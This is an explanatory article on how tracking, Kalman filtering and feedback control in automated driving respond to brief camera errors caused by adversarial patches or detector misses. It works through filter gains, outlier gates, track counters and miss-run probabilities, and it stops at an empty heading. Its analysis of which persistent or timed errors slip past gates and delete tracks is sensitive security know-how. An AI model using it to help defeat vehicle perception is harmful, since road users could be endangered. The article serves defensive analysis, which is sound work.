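# Do State Estimation and Feedback Control Filter Out Brief Perception Errors in Automated Driving?

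## How does a camera image become a steering or braking command, and what is a brief error?

An automated driving system is a set of programs that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle using sensor measurements. Cameras are central to many such systems because signs, lane markings and traffic lights convey their meaning through colour and shape. A neural network searches each camera image for these things and for other road users, but it makes mistakes, such as missing a sign or reporting one that is not there. Some mistakes come from glare or distance, while people cause others deliberately. Since 2018, researchers have demonstrated physically that a specially computed pattern, such as one on a sticker attached to a sign, can make a detection network err.

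A wrong output from the network passes through several more programs before it reaches the brakes. Some of these programs combine the newest image with earlier ones, and a car weighing more than a tonne cannot change its speed much in a twentieth of a second. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 works, argue that a weakness in perception rarely stays isolated and that later stages such as trajectory optimization can amplify it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, stress instead that the complexity of a complete driving system and its constant feedback can make it tolerant of faults in one component.

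### One stop sign, from the camera to the brakes

Automated driving software is usually modular, with separate programs that do separate jobs and pass their results along. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares two widely used examples, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, and describes the same sequence in both. Localization estimates where the vehicle is, perception finds what surrounds it, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control carries them out. Shen and colleagues (2022) found that this design dominates industry-grade systems because engineers can debug it and add safety rules more easily than with a single large network. Learned components have since spread to later stages. Autoware 2.0.0, for example, offers a neural-network planner, which still takes tracked objects as input.

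Suppose a car is traveling at 35 mph toward a junction with a stop sign. The camera takes a picture, or frame, and a detector outputs a box, a class ("stop sign") and a confidence score for each object it finds. A typical detector processes each frame without using earlier ones.

Detectors miss signs even when nobody interferes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a roadside stop sign from 45 m down to 4 m and ran the video through four detectors. YOLO v3 found the unaltered sign in every frame inside 20 m, but in only 80.1% of frames between 20 and 25 m. The older YOLO v2 found it in 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 m and in none from farther away. A car that reacted to every frame separately would repeatedly brake and release as it approached the stop line.

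The tracker exists to prevent this. It keeps a track, a running record of position and velocity, for each object. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the tracker predicts where each known object should be, matches new detections to those predictions, updates the matched tracks, deletes old ones and starts new ones. A timer then publishes the result ten times a second by default, so a late or missing detection does not interrupt the output. Autoware's default detectors use lidar, a laser ranging sensor, but camera-only detection is an option. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which blends each measurement with a prediction. They also commonly require several detections in a row before creating a track and several misses in a row before deleting one.

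The planner receives tracks, so individual frames affect it only indirectly. As long as one of those tracks represents a stop sign that applies to the car's lane, the planner keeps producing trajectories whose speed falls to zero at the stop line.

The controller turns that trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. For speed, Jung and colleagues list a PID controller in both Autoware and Apollo. A PID controller computes its command from the current gap between the desired and actual values, the accumulated sum of past gaps, and the rate at which the gap is changing. The brakes then slow the car, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place.

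That last step makes the system a closed loop, because the vehicle's actions change what its sensors measure next. A car that has begun to brake gets more frames of the sign at close range than one that has not, whereas in a recorded video the sign grows at the same rate regardless of the software's output.

### What a frame is worth in metres

Driving cameras commonly deliver 20 to 30 frames a second. The driving network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, has run at 20 cycles a second and its control loop at 100, so several control commands go out for each new image. The number of frames *n* that a camera takes while the car covers a distance *d* is

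*n* = *ηd* / *v*,

where *η* is the frame rate and *v* the speed. The table applies this to the speeds that Wang and colleagues chose as typical of roads with stop signs.

| Speed | Metres per second | Metres per frame at 20 frames/s | Metres per frame at 30 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11.2 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 30 mph | 13.4 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 35 mph | 15.6 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

At 35 mph and 20 frames per second, the approach from 45 m to 4 m takes about 2.6 seconds, and the camera captures about 52 frames, or six every 5 m.

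A brief error here is a wrong perception output that lasts from one frame to about a second, whatever its cause. At 35 mph, a car travels 0.8 m during one wrong frame and nearly 16 m during one wrong second. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance from that speed at around 20 m, so a one-second error can use up most of the room the car has for stopping.

### Adversarial patches and the errors they cause

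An adversarial patch is a printed, displayed or projected pattern designed to make a vision model err. The designer controls only the pixels inside a limited region, such as part of a sign's face, and uses a computer to search for colours that push the model towards a wrong output. The patch has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, which is a large part of why patches succeed in some frames and fail in others. Patches are one form of what Shen and colleagues call object texture attacks, which made up half of the attacks in their survey. Researchers have put such patterns on stop signs, road surfaces, vehicles, clothing and billboards.

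The resulting errors come in three kinds. In a hiding error, the system misses a real object. In an appearing error, it reports an object that does not exist. In a displacing error, it reports a real object in the wrong place, such as a lane line half a metre too far left. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) also uses the terms *hiding* and *appearing* for the attacks it tested on commercial sign-recognition systems.

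Each kind of error affects a different part of the pipeline. A hidden sign matters once the tracker has deleted its track, or if the tracker never created one. A phantom sign has to last long enough to gain a track. A displaced object usually keeps its track, and the error enters as a bad position measurement, which the filter weights along with the good ones. Hiding an object can lead to a missed stop or a collision, a phantom object can cause needless braking or strand the car, and a displaced object can make the car drift out of its lane.

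### Measuring the detector and measuring the car

Researchers can measure an attack at the component level, as the share of frames in which the perception model gives the wrong output, or at the system level, as a change in what the vehicle does. Shen and colleagues reserve the term "system-level evaluation" for tests that include the full pipeline and closed-loop control, on a real vehicle or in a simulator. For stop signs, they measured how often the car stopped, how often it crossed the stop line, and how far past the line it went.

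In a 2022 survey, only 25.4% of the works tested the whole system, and only 7.4% did so for camera object detection, the most heavily studied target. All the comparable drone studies did. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the gap between the two measures as a central reason for running closed-loop tests on hardware.

Component-level percentages are also easy to misread. The highest overall success rate that Wang and colleagues measured for an existing attack was 71.2%, for a patch against YOLO v2. This is the unweighted average of the miss rates in nine distance bands between 4 and 45 m. The same average for the clean sign is about 66%, because YOLO v2 didn't detect it beyond 20 m, so most of the attack's apparent success came from the detector's limited range. The patch did raise the miss rate between 4 and 5 m from zero to 41.8%. But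 an average over all distances hides where the misses occur, which matters a great deal for braking.

A frame-by-frame percentage also leaves out the order of the misses. Ten misses in twenty frames could fall on every second frame, or come in a row and leave half a second without a detection. Some researchers therefore report the best success rate over a window of consecutive frames, which is closer to what a tracker responds to.

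### Three situations that share the word "brief"

The literature on short errors mixes cases that have different causes.

In a momentary display, the pattern itself is present only for an instant. A projector or digital billboard can produce one. The survey by Shen and colleagues includes a 2020 study of "split-second" phantom images by Nassi and colleagues and a 2021 study of "short-lived" projected patterns by Lovisotto and colleagues.

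In an intermittent failure, the patch stays in place but causes errors in only some frames. In tests by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v3 missed one printed stop sign with a patch in 62% of frames between 20 and 25 m, compared with 20% for a clean sign. It missed the patched sign in about one frame in ten between 15 and 20 m and in none between 5 and 15 m, so its output contained only isolated gaps over the last 20 m.

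In a short exposure, the patch is permanent and may work in every frame, but the car soon passes it. The length of the error depends on geometry and speed. If a patch works only within 10 m, a car at 35 mph gets about 13 bad frames at 20 frames a second, and a car at 10 mph gets about 45. In simulation, Shen and colleagues found that a stop-sign attack that was highly effective within 10 m made the car run the stop line at 10 mph but failed at every speed from 15 to 30 mph. At 10 mph, the missed detections lasted long enough for the tracker to delete the sign.

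A momentary display and an intermittent failure can give a tracker identical input. The tracker receives a list of detections for each frame, and the list doesn't record why a detection is missing. It performs the same calculations on three empty frames whether a projector or a badly lit sticker caused them, so a designer can ask how many missed frames the tracker can tolerate without knowing their cause.

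A sticker and a display that someone switches on and off pose very different threats. With a sticker, distance, angle and sunlight determine which frames are wrong, and the person who placed it has little control over them. The sticker also stays in place, so it affects every passing car and anyone can find and remove it. Someone using a display can choose when the wrong frames occur, group them together, and leave nothing behind to inspect. Statistics measured on stickers may therefore describe displays badly, which limits how widely the published simulations apply. Wang and colleagues reproduced their measured miss rates by deleting detections at random within each distance band. This is a reasonable model of scattered failures but a poor model of deliberately timed errors. It is probably somewhat optimistic even for a sticker, since neighbouring frames share the same light and nearly the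 same angle and are likely to fail together.

### What there is to explain

An attack can fool a detector in many frames and leave the driving unchanged. One possible explanation is filtering over time. The tracker fills in missed detections, the Kalman filter gives a stray position limited weight, and the controller and the car's mass smooth out the remaining error. Each of these steps depends on assumptions, such as that the wrong frames are few, are not all consecutive, and follow correct detections.

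At least two other explanations could account for the same uneventful drive. The patch may fail at the distances where the car has to decide, leaving little error to filter, or another source of information may overrule the camera. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the second case in the CARLA driving simulator. The patches shifted a driving network's predicted direction to the left, but the steering command stayed normal because the driving program had a rule that followed GPS route points whenever the network strayed too far from them. With that program's rules switched off, the same kind of patch took the car out of its lane. The rule would also have protected against a long error, so its protection did not depend on the error being brief. To identify which mechanism is at work, an experimenter has to change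 one part of the system while keeping the patch the same, as Wong and colleagues did.

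## How much of a one-frame error survives a Kalman filter?

The Kalman filter is the easiest step between detection and braking to analyse on paper. Its equations are short, and anyone who knows its settings can calculate how far one wrong measurement moves the estimate and how long the effect lasts. This calculation applies mainly to errors that shift an object's measured position. When the detector misses the object altogether, the filter has no measurement to use and continues predicting.

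### Prediction, update and gain

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced the filter. It keeps an estimate of an object's state, usually position and velocity, and a covariance matrix that describes how uncertain the estimate is. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026), a tutorial on control theory, divides the processing of each new measurement into prediction and update.

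The prediction step moves the previous estimate forward by one frame:

*x̄* = *A* *x̂*

*P̄* = *A* *P̂* *A*ᵀ + *Q*

Here *x* is the state and *P* is its covariance. A bar marks a predicted value, and a hat marks a corrected one. The matrix *A* is the motion model. For an object at constant velocity, it adds the velocity times the frame interval *T* to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. The matrix *Q*, the process noise, represents everything the motion model omits, such as braking, and adds uncertainty to every prediction.

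The update step brings in the new measurement *z*:

*K* = *P̄* *C*ᵀ (*C* *P̄* *C*ᵀ + *N*)⁻¹

*x̂* = *x̄* + *K* (*z* − *C* *x̄*)

*P̂* = (*I* − *K* *C*) *P̄*

The matrix *C* selects the part of the state that the sensor measures, here the position. The measurement noise has variance *N*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The difference *z* − *C* *x̄* between the measurement and its predicted value is called the innovation, and the gain *K* is the weight the filter gives to the innovation.

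Li describes the update as a weighted average and illustrates this with two thermometers. One reads 23 °C and the other 27 °C, and the first has a third of the second's error variance. The best estimate gives the first reading three times the weight of the second, which yields 24 °C. If the first reading were a filter's prediction and the second a new measurement, the innovation (the difference between them) would be 4 degrees. The gain would be a quarter, so the filter would correct its prediction by 1 degree.

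### How the assumed noise sets the gain

With a single measured quantity, the position gain is *P̄* / (*P̄* + *N*). A designer who expects a noisy sensor chooses a large *N*, which makes the gain small. A designer who expects objects to change speed abruptly chooses a large *Q*, which increases *P̄* and therefore the gain.

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* derived the filter's coefficients, which set the weight of each measurement, from an equation for the error covariance. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* that this covariance does not depend on the measured values, so a designer can compute it beforehand. A wildly implausible position therefore gets the same weight as a good one.

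If the frame rate and noise settings stay fixed, the gain settles to a constant. *Neural-Enhanced Micro-Kalman Filtering for Satellite Tracking* (2026) saves computation by using a constant gain calculated once, offline. The same analysis shows that the estimation error is then asymptotically stable, so a one-time disturbance dies out. For a constant-velocity tracker, Li writes the constant gain as two numbers, *α* for position and *β*/*T* for velocity. Engineers call the result an α-β filter.

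Kalata (1984), in *The Tracking Index*, reduced the choice of both numbers to a single ratio,

*λ* = *σ*ₐ*T*² / *σ*_z,

where *σ*ₐ is the typical size of the object's unpredictable acceleration and *σ*_z the typical measurement error. The optimal gains then satisfy *β* = 2(2 − *α*) − 4√(1 − *α*) and *λ* = *β*/√(1 − *α*). A position gain of 0.3 goes with a velocity gain of 0.053 and a tracking index of 0.064. At 20 frames a second, a designer arrives at these values by assuming measurement errors of about 0.2 m and unpredictable accelerations of about 5 m/s², which is hard braking.

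In the next table, the measurement error stays at 0.2 m and the assumed acceleration varies. The last two columns show the immediate effect of one measurement that is wrong by 2 m.

| Assumed acceleration | *α* | *β* | Position error | False velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.29 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 5.1 m/s² | 0.30 | 0.053 | 0.60 m | 2.1 m/s |
| 20 m/s² | 0.51 | 0.176 | 1.01 m | 7.0 m/s |

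From the first row to the last, the position error grows by a factor of about 3.5 and the false velocity by a factor of 15. Settings that let a tracker follow sudden manoeuvres therefore increase velocity errors far more than position errors.

These gains apply once the filter has settled, and a new track starts with higher ones. If a filter has no initial information about velocity and negligible process noise, its estimate after three measurements is the straight line that best fits them, and the newest point has a weight of five sixths in the position estimate. A 2 m error in that third measurement moves the position estimate by 1.7 m and adds 20 m/s of false velocity. Practical trackers usually limit this effect by starting from a plausible range of velocities, but an error in the first few frames of a track still distorts the estimate more than the same error would later.

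### One wrong measurement at 20 frames a second

This example uses an established track with *T* = 0.05 s, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.053. The object moves at constant velocity, and the estimate is correct before the error. We can leave out ordinary measurement noise because the equations are linear, so its effect adds to that of the error. The same arithmetic applies to the many camera trackers that filter box coordinates in pixels.

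Let *p* and *u* be the errors in estimated position and velocity, and *m* the error in the new measurement. Each frame changes them as follows:

predicted position error: *p̄* = *p* + *T* *u*

innovation: *r* = *m* − *p̄*

new position error: *p̄* + *α* *r*

new velocity error: *u* + (*β*/*T*) *r*

In frame 0 the measurement is wrong by 2 m, so the innovation is 2 m. The position estimate moves by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 m and the velocity estimate by (0.053/0.05) × 2 = 2.12 m/s. By frame 1 the velocity error has increased the error in the predicted position to 0.706 m. If the measurement is now correct, the innovation is −0.706 m, which reduces the position error to 0.49 m and the velocity error to 1.37 m/s. The table continues this calculation and compares it with a case in which every measurement from frame 0 onwards is wrong by 2 m.

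| Frame | Time (s) | Position error, one wrong frame (m) | Velocity error, one wrong frame (m/s) | Position error, lasting error (m) | Velocity error, lasting error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 2.12 | 0.60 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.79 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 2.01 | 4.56 |
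| 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.41 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.52 | 2.35 | 2.88 |
| 12 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.38 | 2.25 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 2.02 | −0.19 |

After a single wrong frame, the position error starts at 30% of the measurement error and falls to about 0.2 m within four frames. The velocity error takes longer to disappear. It changes sign at frame 4 because the corrections that remove the false position also push the velocity estimate the other way. At frame 8, the velocity is still off by half a metre per second, although the position error is within 2 cm. The velocity error stays below 0.1 m/s only from frame 18, nearly a second after the wrong frame.

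From the equations, the error with these gains oscillates, and its amplitude is multiplied by √(1 − *α*), or 0.84, each frame. About 3% of the amplitude is left after 20 frames.

### An error that lasts a quarter of a second

The lasting error starts the same way, but no correct measurement follows to pull the estimate back. After five wrong measurements, the estimate is off by the full 2 m. Its error peaks at 2.35 m at frame 8 because the filter has also estimated a false velocity, and then settles at 2 m.

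The filter has no way to correct this, because it updates the estimate using only the innovation, which is zero once the estimate agrees with the false position. A Kalman filter of this kind averages out errors that change from frame to frame, but it follows a constant offset just as it would follow a real object that had moved 2 m.

Engineers have to handle a known sensor bias separately. *Topics in Mitigating Radar Bias* (Serakos, Gray and Youssef, 2008) estimates the biases of two radars tracking the same missile from the difference between their readings. A camera working alone provides no second set of readings for this comparison.

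A second sensor also reduces the effect of a camera error. The collision warning system that Ma and colleagues describe combines camera and radar measurements in one Kalman filter. If the example included a second, correct position sensor with the same noise as the camera, and the designer recalculated the gain, a one-frame camera error of 2 m would move the estimate by about 0.35 m instead of 0.6 m. A lasting camera error of 2 m, which smoothing over time would not reduce, would leave the estimate 1 m out, halfway between the two sensors' measurements.

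### Why a false velocity can matter more than a false position

Driving software uses velocity to work out where an object will be in the next few seconds, so a velocity error can have larger consequences than the position error that came with it. The warning rule in the system of Ma and colleagues shows the size of the difference. It gives a red alert when the object ahead is getting closer and its distance is less than

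1.2*s* + *s*² / (0.8*g*),

where *s* is the closing speed and *g* is 9.8 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the alert begins at 24.8 m. Suppose the tracker from the example receives one measurement that puts the object 2 m too near. The estimated distance falls by 0.6 m, but the estimated closing speed rises to 12.1 m/s, and the alert distance becomes 33.3 m. The false velocity has moved the threshold by 8.5 m, about fourteen times as much as the false position has moved the object.

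The effect is brief, and after two correct frames the threshold is only 3 m too far out. In Ma and colleagues' model, the human driver brakes only when the red light has lasted for a full reaction time, so an alert this short would not affect the driver's braking. An automatic braking function that acted on the first red frame would not have this delay to protect it.

A velocity error can also interfere with matching detections to tracks, because the tracker searches for each object near its predicted position. Jia, Lu and colleagues showed in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) that a false velocity can pull a track away from its object.

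### No upper limit on one measurement's influence

The filter reduces all errors by the same proportion, however large, and never rejects an outlier. A 2 m error moves the estimate by 0.6 m. A 20 m error would move it by 6 m and add 21 m/s of false velocity, and a 200 m error would have ten times that effect.

*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single corrupted measurement can change the output of a standard Kalman filter without limit. The same is true of the extended Kalman filter, its usual adaptation to nonlinear motion. The output is a probability distribution over possible states. The paper compares the output computed with the original measurement to the output computed with a corrupted one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It defines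 a filter as outlier-robust if this divergence stays below some limit however large the corruption becomes. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) states that linear-Gaussian updates in general are not outlier-robust.

For the tracker in the example, the covariance does not depend on the measurements, so both versions have the same covariance and differ only in their estimates. The divergence is then *α* *δ*² / (2*N*), where *δ* is the size of the corruption. With *N* = 0.04 m², the divergence is 15 for a 2 m error and 1,500 for a 20 m error.

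Because the covariance is fixed, it also gives a planner no indication of the error. Once settled, the example filter reports a standard deviation of √(*αN*), or 0.11 m, for its position estimate. It reports the same figure just after the outlier, when the estimate is wrong by more than five of those standard deviations.

Truzman, Revach and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier-Insensitive Kalman Filtering*, attribute the filter's sensitivity to outliers to its squared penalty. The update minimises a weighted sum of squared distances to the prediction and the measurement, so a measurement's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance. Walsh (2025), in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*, a US Navy report, gives the same explanation in terms of probability. Only 0.3% of a Gaussian distribution lies more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a filter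 that assumes Gaussian noise treats a very distant measurement as strong evidence that the object has moved. In Walsh's example of a constant-velocity tracker, the effects of outliers on the estimated path are "often abrupt and enduring".

Outliers did similar damage in simulations by Duran-Martin and colleagues, who tracked an object moving in two dimensions for 1,000 steps and repeated the run 500 times. In one version, each measurement had a 5% chance of coming from a distribution centred on twice the true position. The plain Kalman filter was not robust to these errors, while filters that discounted or discarded distant measurements followed the true path.

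### What a gate rejects and what it lets through

Designers can add the missing limit with a gate, a test that discards a measurement whose innovation is implausibly large. The usual test statistic is the normalised squared innovation,

*d*² = *r*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *r*, with *S* = *C* *P̄* *C*ᵀ + *N*.

The matrix *S* is the innovation's expected covariance, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement. With one measured quantity, *d*² is the squared innovation divided by its variance, so a threshold of 9 rejects any measurement more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If the noise is Gaussian, this discards 0.3% of good measurements, or about one every 17 seconds on each track at 20 frames a second. With two measured quantities, the share of good measurements above a threshold *g* is e^(−*g*/2), so a threshold of 9.2 discards 1%.

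For the tracker in the example, *S* is *N*/(1 − *α*), or 0.057 m², and its square root is 0.24 m, so the gate rejects measurements more than 0.72 m from the prediction. The 2 m error has a *d*² of 70, so the filter discards that measurement and continues on its prediction, without the disturbance shown in the left half of the table.

Smaller errors pass the gate. An offset of half a metre, for example, has a *d*² of only 4.4. The largest error that can pass in a single frame, 0.72 m, moves the position estimate by 0.22 m and adds 0.76 m/s of false velocity. This velocity is 3*σ*ₐ*T*, the most that one frame can add through a three-standard-deviation gate in a settled α-β filter with Kalata's gains. It is three times the velocity change that the assumed acceleration could produce between two frames. The limit does not depend on the measurement noise, because assuming a noisier camera widens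 the gate but lowers the gain. A gate therefore bounds the effect of one frame, provided that the track has settled.

The test gives no such bound for errors across a series of frames. A persistent half-metre offset passes every time, and the estimate shifts to match it in about five frames. Each test compares the new measurement with a prediction that earlier errors may already have shifted, so a large displacement can build up even when every innovation (the difference between measurement and prediction) is small.

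If a 2 m error persists, the gate rejects it at first, so the filter receives no position update, just as if the object had not been detected. Without accepted measurements, the filter's uncertainty grows and the gate widens. Under the example's settings, the gate rejects fourteen measurements in a row and accepts the fifteenth, 0.7 seconds after the first, provided the tracker has not dropped the track by then. The position gain has meanwhile risen from 0.3 to 0.92, so the estimate jumps by 1.8 m in a single frame, which is a later and more abrupt change than it would have made without the gate.

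A designer could stop the gate from widening by scaling the innovation by the measurement noise alone, as the thresholded filter of Duran-Martin and colleagues does. The limit then stays fixed however uncertain the prediction becomes, but the filter may permanently reject the real object's measurements once its prediction has drifted far enough. In the simulations with doubled positions, this filter's errors had a heavy tail, with very large errors in some runs. Rejecting good measurements is one possible cause.

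A large innovation can mean that the sensor is wrong or that the object has done something the motion model did not predict, such as an emergency stop. Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally (Distributional-)Robust Kalman Filtering*, separates outliers in the measurement from outliers in the system itself and notes that they call for somewhat conflicting responses. A filter should suppress the first kind and follow the second, but it often cannot distinguish them from a single frame of one sensor, and no setting of the threshold avoids this problem.

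### The noise assumptions that a deliberate error breaks

The standard Kalman filter, as Walsh describes it, assumes that the noise is independent, Gaussian and centred on zero, with a known covariance. Walsh warns that the filter can perform poorly if any of these assumptions fails. An error introduced deliberately to displace the measurement can violate all of them at once. It pushes the measurement in a consistent direction, so its mean is not zero, and it affects neighbouring frames alike, so the errors are not independent. It can also be much larger than anything in the data from which the designer estimated *N*.

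The most harm comes when measurement errors are no longer independent with zero mean, because averaging works by cancelling errors that have those properties. In the example, independent measurement errors of 0.2 m cause errors of only about 0.1 m in the position estimate, while a constant error of 0.2 m shifts the estimate by the full 0.2 m. Glare or a badly calibrated camera, like an attack, can produce errors that persist from one frame to the next.

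The innovations could in principle reveal a bias, but only a few frames are available to detect it. When the filter's assumptions hold, the innovations are uncorrelated and scatter evenly around zero, whereas a bias puts several in a row on the same side. With a lasting offset of half a metre, the first four innovations are 0.50, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.07 m. All four are on the same side, but ordinary noise produces such a run one time in eight. Their normalised squares add up to 6.9, while the total for four good measurements averages 4 and exceeds 9.5 one time in twenty. Neither test would raise an alarm at a sensible threshold, and by the fifth frame the estimate has shifted by the whole offset, so the innovations then contain little evidence of it.

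## How many missed frames can a tracker ride out?

When the detector misses an object, the Kalman filter has no measurement to correct its prediction with, so its gain has no effect. The tracker then keeps or drops the object using a much simpler mechanism, a pair of counters. One counts detections towards creating a track, and the other counts misses towards deleting it.

### From separate detections to a track

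Most driving systems track by detection, matching each frame's detections to the predicted positions of known objects. As *TrackShield* (2026) describes, the tracker keeps an unmatched track in a buffer before deleting it.

Engineers call the matching step data association. The most common measure of a match is intersection over union, the area the predicted and detected boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Jia and colleagues chose it for their study partly because both Apollo and Autoware used it. An assignment algorithm picks the best overall set of pairs, and the tracker then discards pairs whose overlap is too small.

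For two boxes of equal size, one shifted along its length by a fraction *f* of that length, the overlap is (1 − *f*)/(1 + *f*). *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) accepted overlaps down to 0.1 on the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives. At that threshold, a detection can be 82% of a car's length ahead of or behind the prediction and still match. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* now combines several limits. According to its documentation, it sets a maximum distance of 1 to 5 m between detection and prediction, depending on the classes involved, and also restricts the object's area.

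A tracker creates a track only after *H* consecutive detections (the hit count), which screens out occasional false detections. It deletes the track after *R* consecutive misses (the reserved age), so that occasional shorter gaps don't end the track. During a gap the track coasts, meaning that the tracker moves it forward using prediction alone. One successful match resets the count of misses to zero.

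Whether a frame counts as missed depends on the detector's confidence threshold. ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, sets two thresholds. According to *TrackShield*, a detection between them cannot start a track but can keep an existing one alive, because a low score often means that the object is blurred or partly hidden. A patch that only lowers the detector's confidence may therefore cause no misses. But weak false detections can keep a phantom track alive in the same way.

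### Why counting is not smoothing

Without measurements, a Kalman filter would keep predicting an object's position forever, even if the object had gone. The counters don't correct a position that is 2 m out, because a misplaced detection that matches its track still counts as a hit. So *R* protects against hiding errors and *H* against appearing errors, while the filter's gain and gate limit displacing errors.

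The two mechanisms interact when a tracker also uses the gate for matching. In the earlier example, an object's measured position jumped by 2 m and stayed there, and the gate rejected fourteen measurements before accepting the fifteenth. In such a tracker each rejection counts as a miss, so with *R* = 6 the track would be deleted long before the gate had widened enough to accept the new position. With *H* = 4, the rejected detections would by then have formed a new track in the wrong place. The gate would therefore have delayed the lasting error by about 0.2 seconds instead of 0.7 seconds.

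### Published settings in seconds and metres

Counting consecutive misses is the most common way to end a track, according to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024). The numbers vary widely. In a 2023 stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues tested three pairs: (4, 6) from Baidu Apollo, (3, 5) from Autoware.AI, the older generation of Autoware, and (4, 40) from a research paper. Jia and colleagues used (6, 60), which they called the recommended setting at 30 frames a second, and also tried (2, 5).

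The table converts these counts into time and into distance at 35 mph. For the three pairs in the stop-sign study, it assumes 20 frames a second, the camera rate Wang and colleagues used in their calculations.

| Setting | Frames/s | *H* | *R* | Time and distance to create a track | Time and distance to delete a track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended setting in Jia and colleagues | 30 | 6 | 60 | 0.20 s, 3.1 m | 2.0 s, 31 m |
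| Research paper in the stop-sign study | 20 | 4 | 40 | 0.20 s, 3.1 m | 2.0 s, 31 m |
| Baidu Apollo | 20 | 4 | 6 | 0.20 s, 3.1 m | 0.30 s, 4.7 m |
| Autoware.AI | 20 | 3 | 5 | 0.15 s, 2.3 m | 0.25 s, 3.9 m |
| Smaller setting in Jia and colleagues | 30 | 2 | 5 | 0.07 s, 1.0 m | 0.17 s, 2.6 m |

The first two rows apply the same rule at different frame rates. The rule comes from Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019), who set the creation threshold to 0.2 times the frame rate and the deletion threshold to twice the frame rate in *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks*. They chose these values for tracking accuracy on the training videos of MOT16, a benchmark made up mostly of pedestrian scenes, so the rule was not a recommendation for driving.

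Their tracker also differs from the ones in Apollo and Autoware.AI because it follows each object by its appearance from frame to frame. The two seconds start only when this visual tracking becomes unreliable, and the tracker then tries to find the lost object by comparing its appearance with new detections. A tracker that matches by overlap alone can't use appearance to find an object after a long gap, so two seconds is a generous limit for it.

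Trackers for driving mostly use shorter limits. *Immortal Tracker* reports that earlier ones typically dropped a track after fewer than five missed frames, or less than half a second at the Waymo dataset's ten frames a second. Autoware's current tracker instead uses a time limit, 1.0 second by default, in which a car at 35 mph travels 16 m. Autoware's 2025 documentation also listed a threshold of three measurements for treating a track of an unknown object as confident.

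### Where the 98% figure comes from

Jia and colleagues argued that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in over 98% of frames to affect tracking, and that no existing attack came close. They used the figure to motivate a different attack, which displaces a track instead of suppressing its detections. Later papers have repeated the number. For example, *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that a detection attack must reach "at least a 98% success rate across 60 consecutive frames".

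The figure is 59/60, or 98.3%. With *R* = 60, a single detection resets the count, so deleting a track takes 60 consecutive misses, and 98.3% is the highest miss rate over 60 frames at which the tracker keeps the track. The same arithmetic gives 83% for Apollo's *R* = 6 and 80% for Autoware.AI's *R* = 5. Jia and colleagues noted that real deployments usually use smaller values of *R* and *H* than the recommended ones.

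The effect of a per-frame miss rate also depends on how many frames in a row the detector must miss. If each frame fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of missing every frame in a given run of *n* is *pⁿ*. At a miss rate of 98%, the chance for a run of 60 is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30, so even an attack that meets the quoted figure would usually fail to delete the track in a given two-second window. At 70%, the chance is about 5 in 10 billion for a run of 60, but 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, for a run of six.

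A run of misses can start at any frame, so a designer should consider the whole approach, which lasts about 52 frames at 35 mph and 20 frames a second. The next table gives the chance that those frames include at least one run long enough to delete a track.

| Share of frames missed | *R* = 6 (0.3 s) | *R* = 40 (2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | practically zero |
| 50% | 33% | practically zero |
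| 70% | 90% | 3 in a million |
| 90% | over 99% | 3% |
| 98% | over 99% | 55% |

So the 98% claim is roughly right for a tracker that waits two seconds, but badly wrong for one that waits 0.3 seconds. At 0.3 seconds, a detector that misses 70% of frames will probably lose the sign at some point, and one that misses half of them has a one-in-three chance of losing it.

After losing a track, the tracker also creates a new one after *H* consecutive detections, but such a run is unlikely at high miss rates. If the detector finds the sign in 30% of frames, independently, the chance of four detections in a row somewhere in the 52 frames is about one in four. In most such approaches to the sign, the tracker would never create a track, so *R* would not matter. The 98% figure applies only to objects already being tracked.

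### Misses that come in clusters

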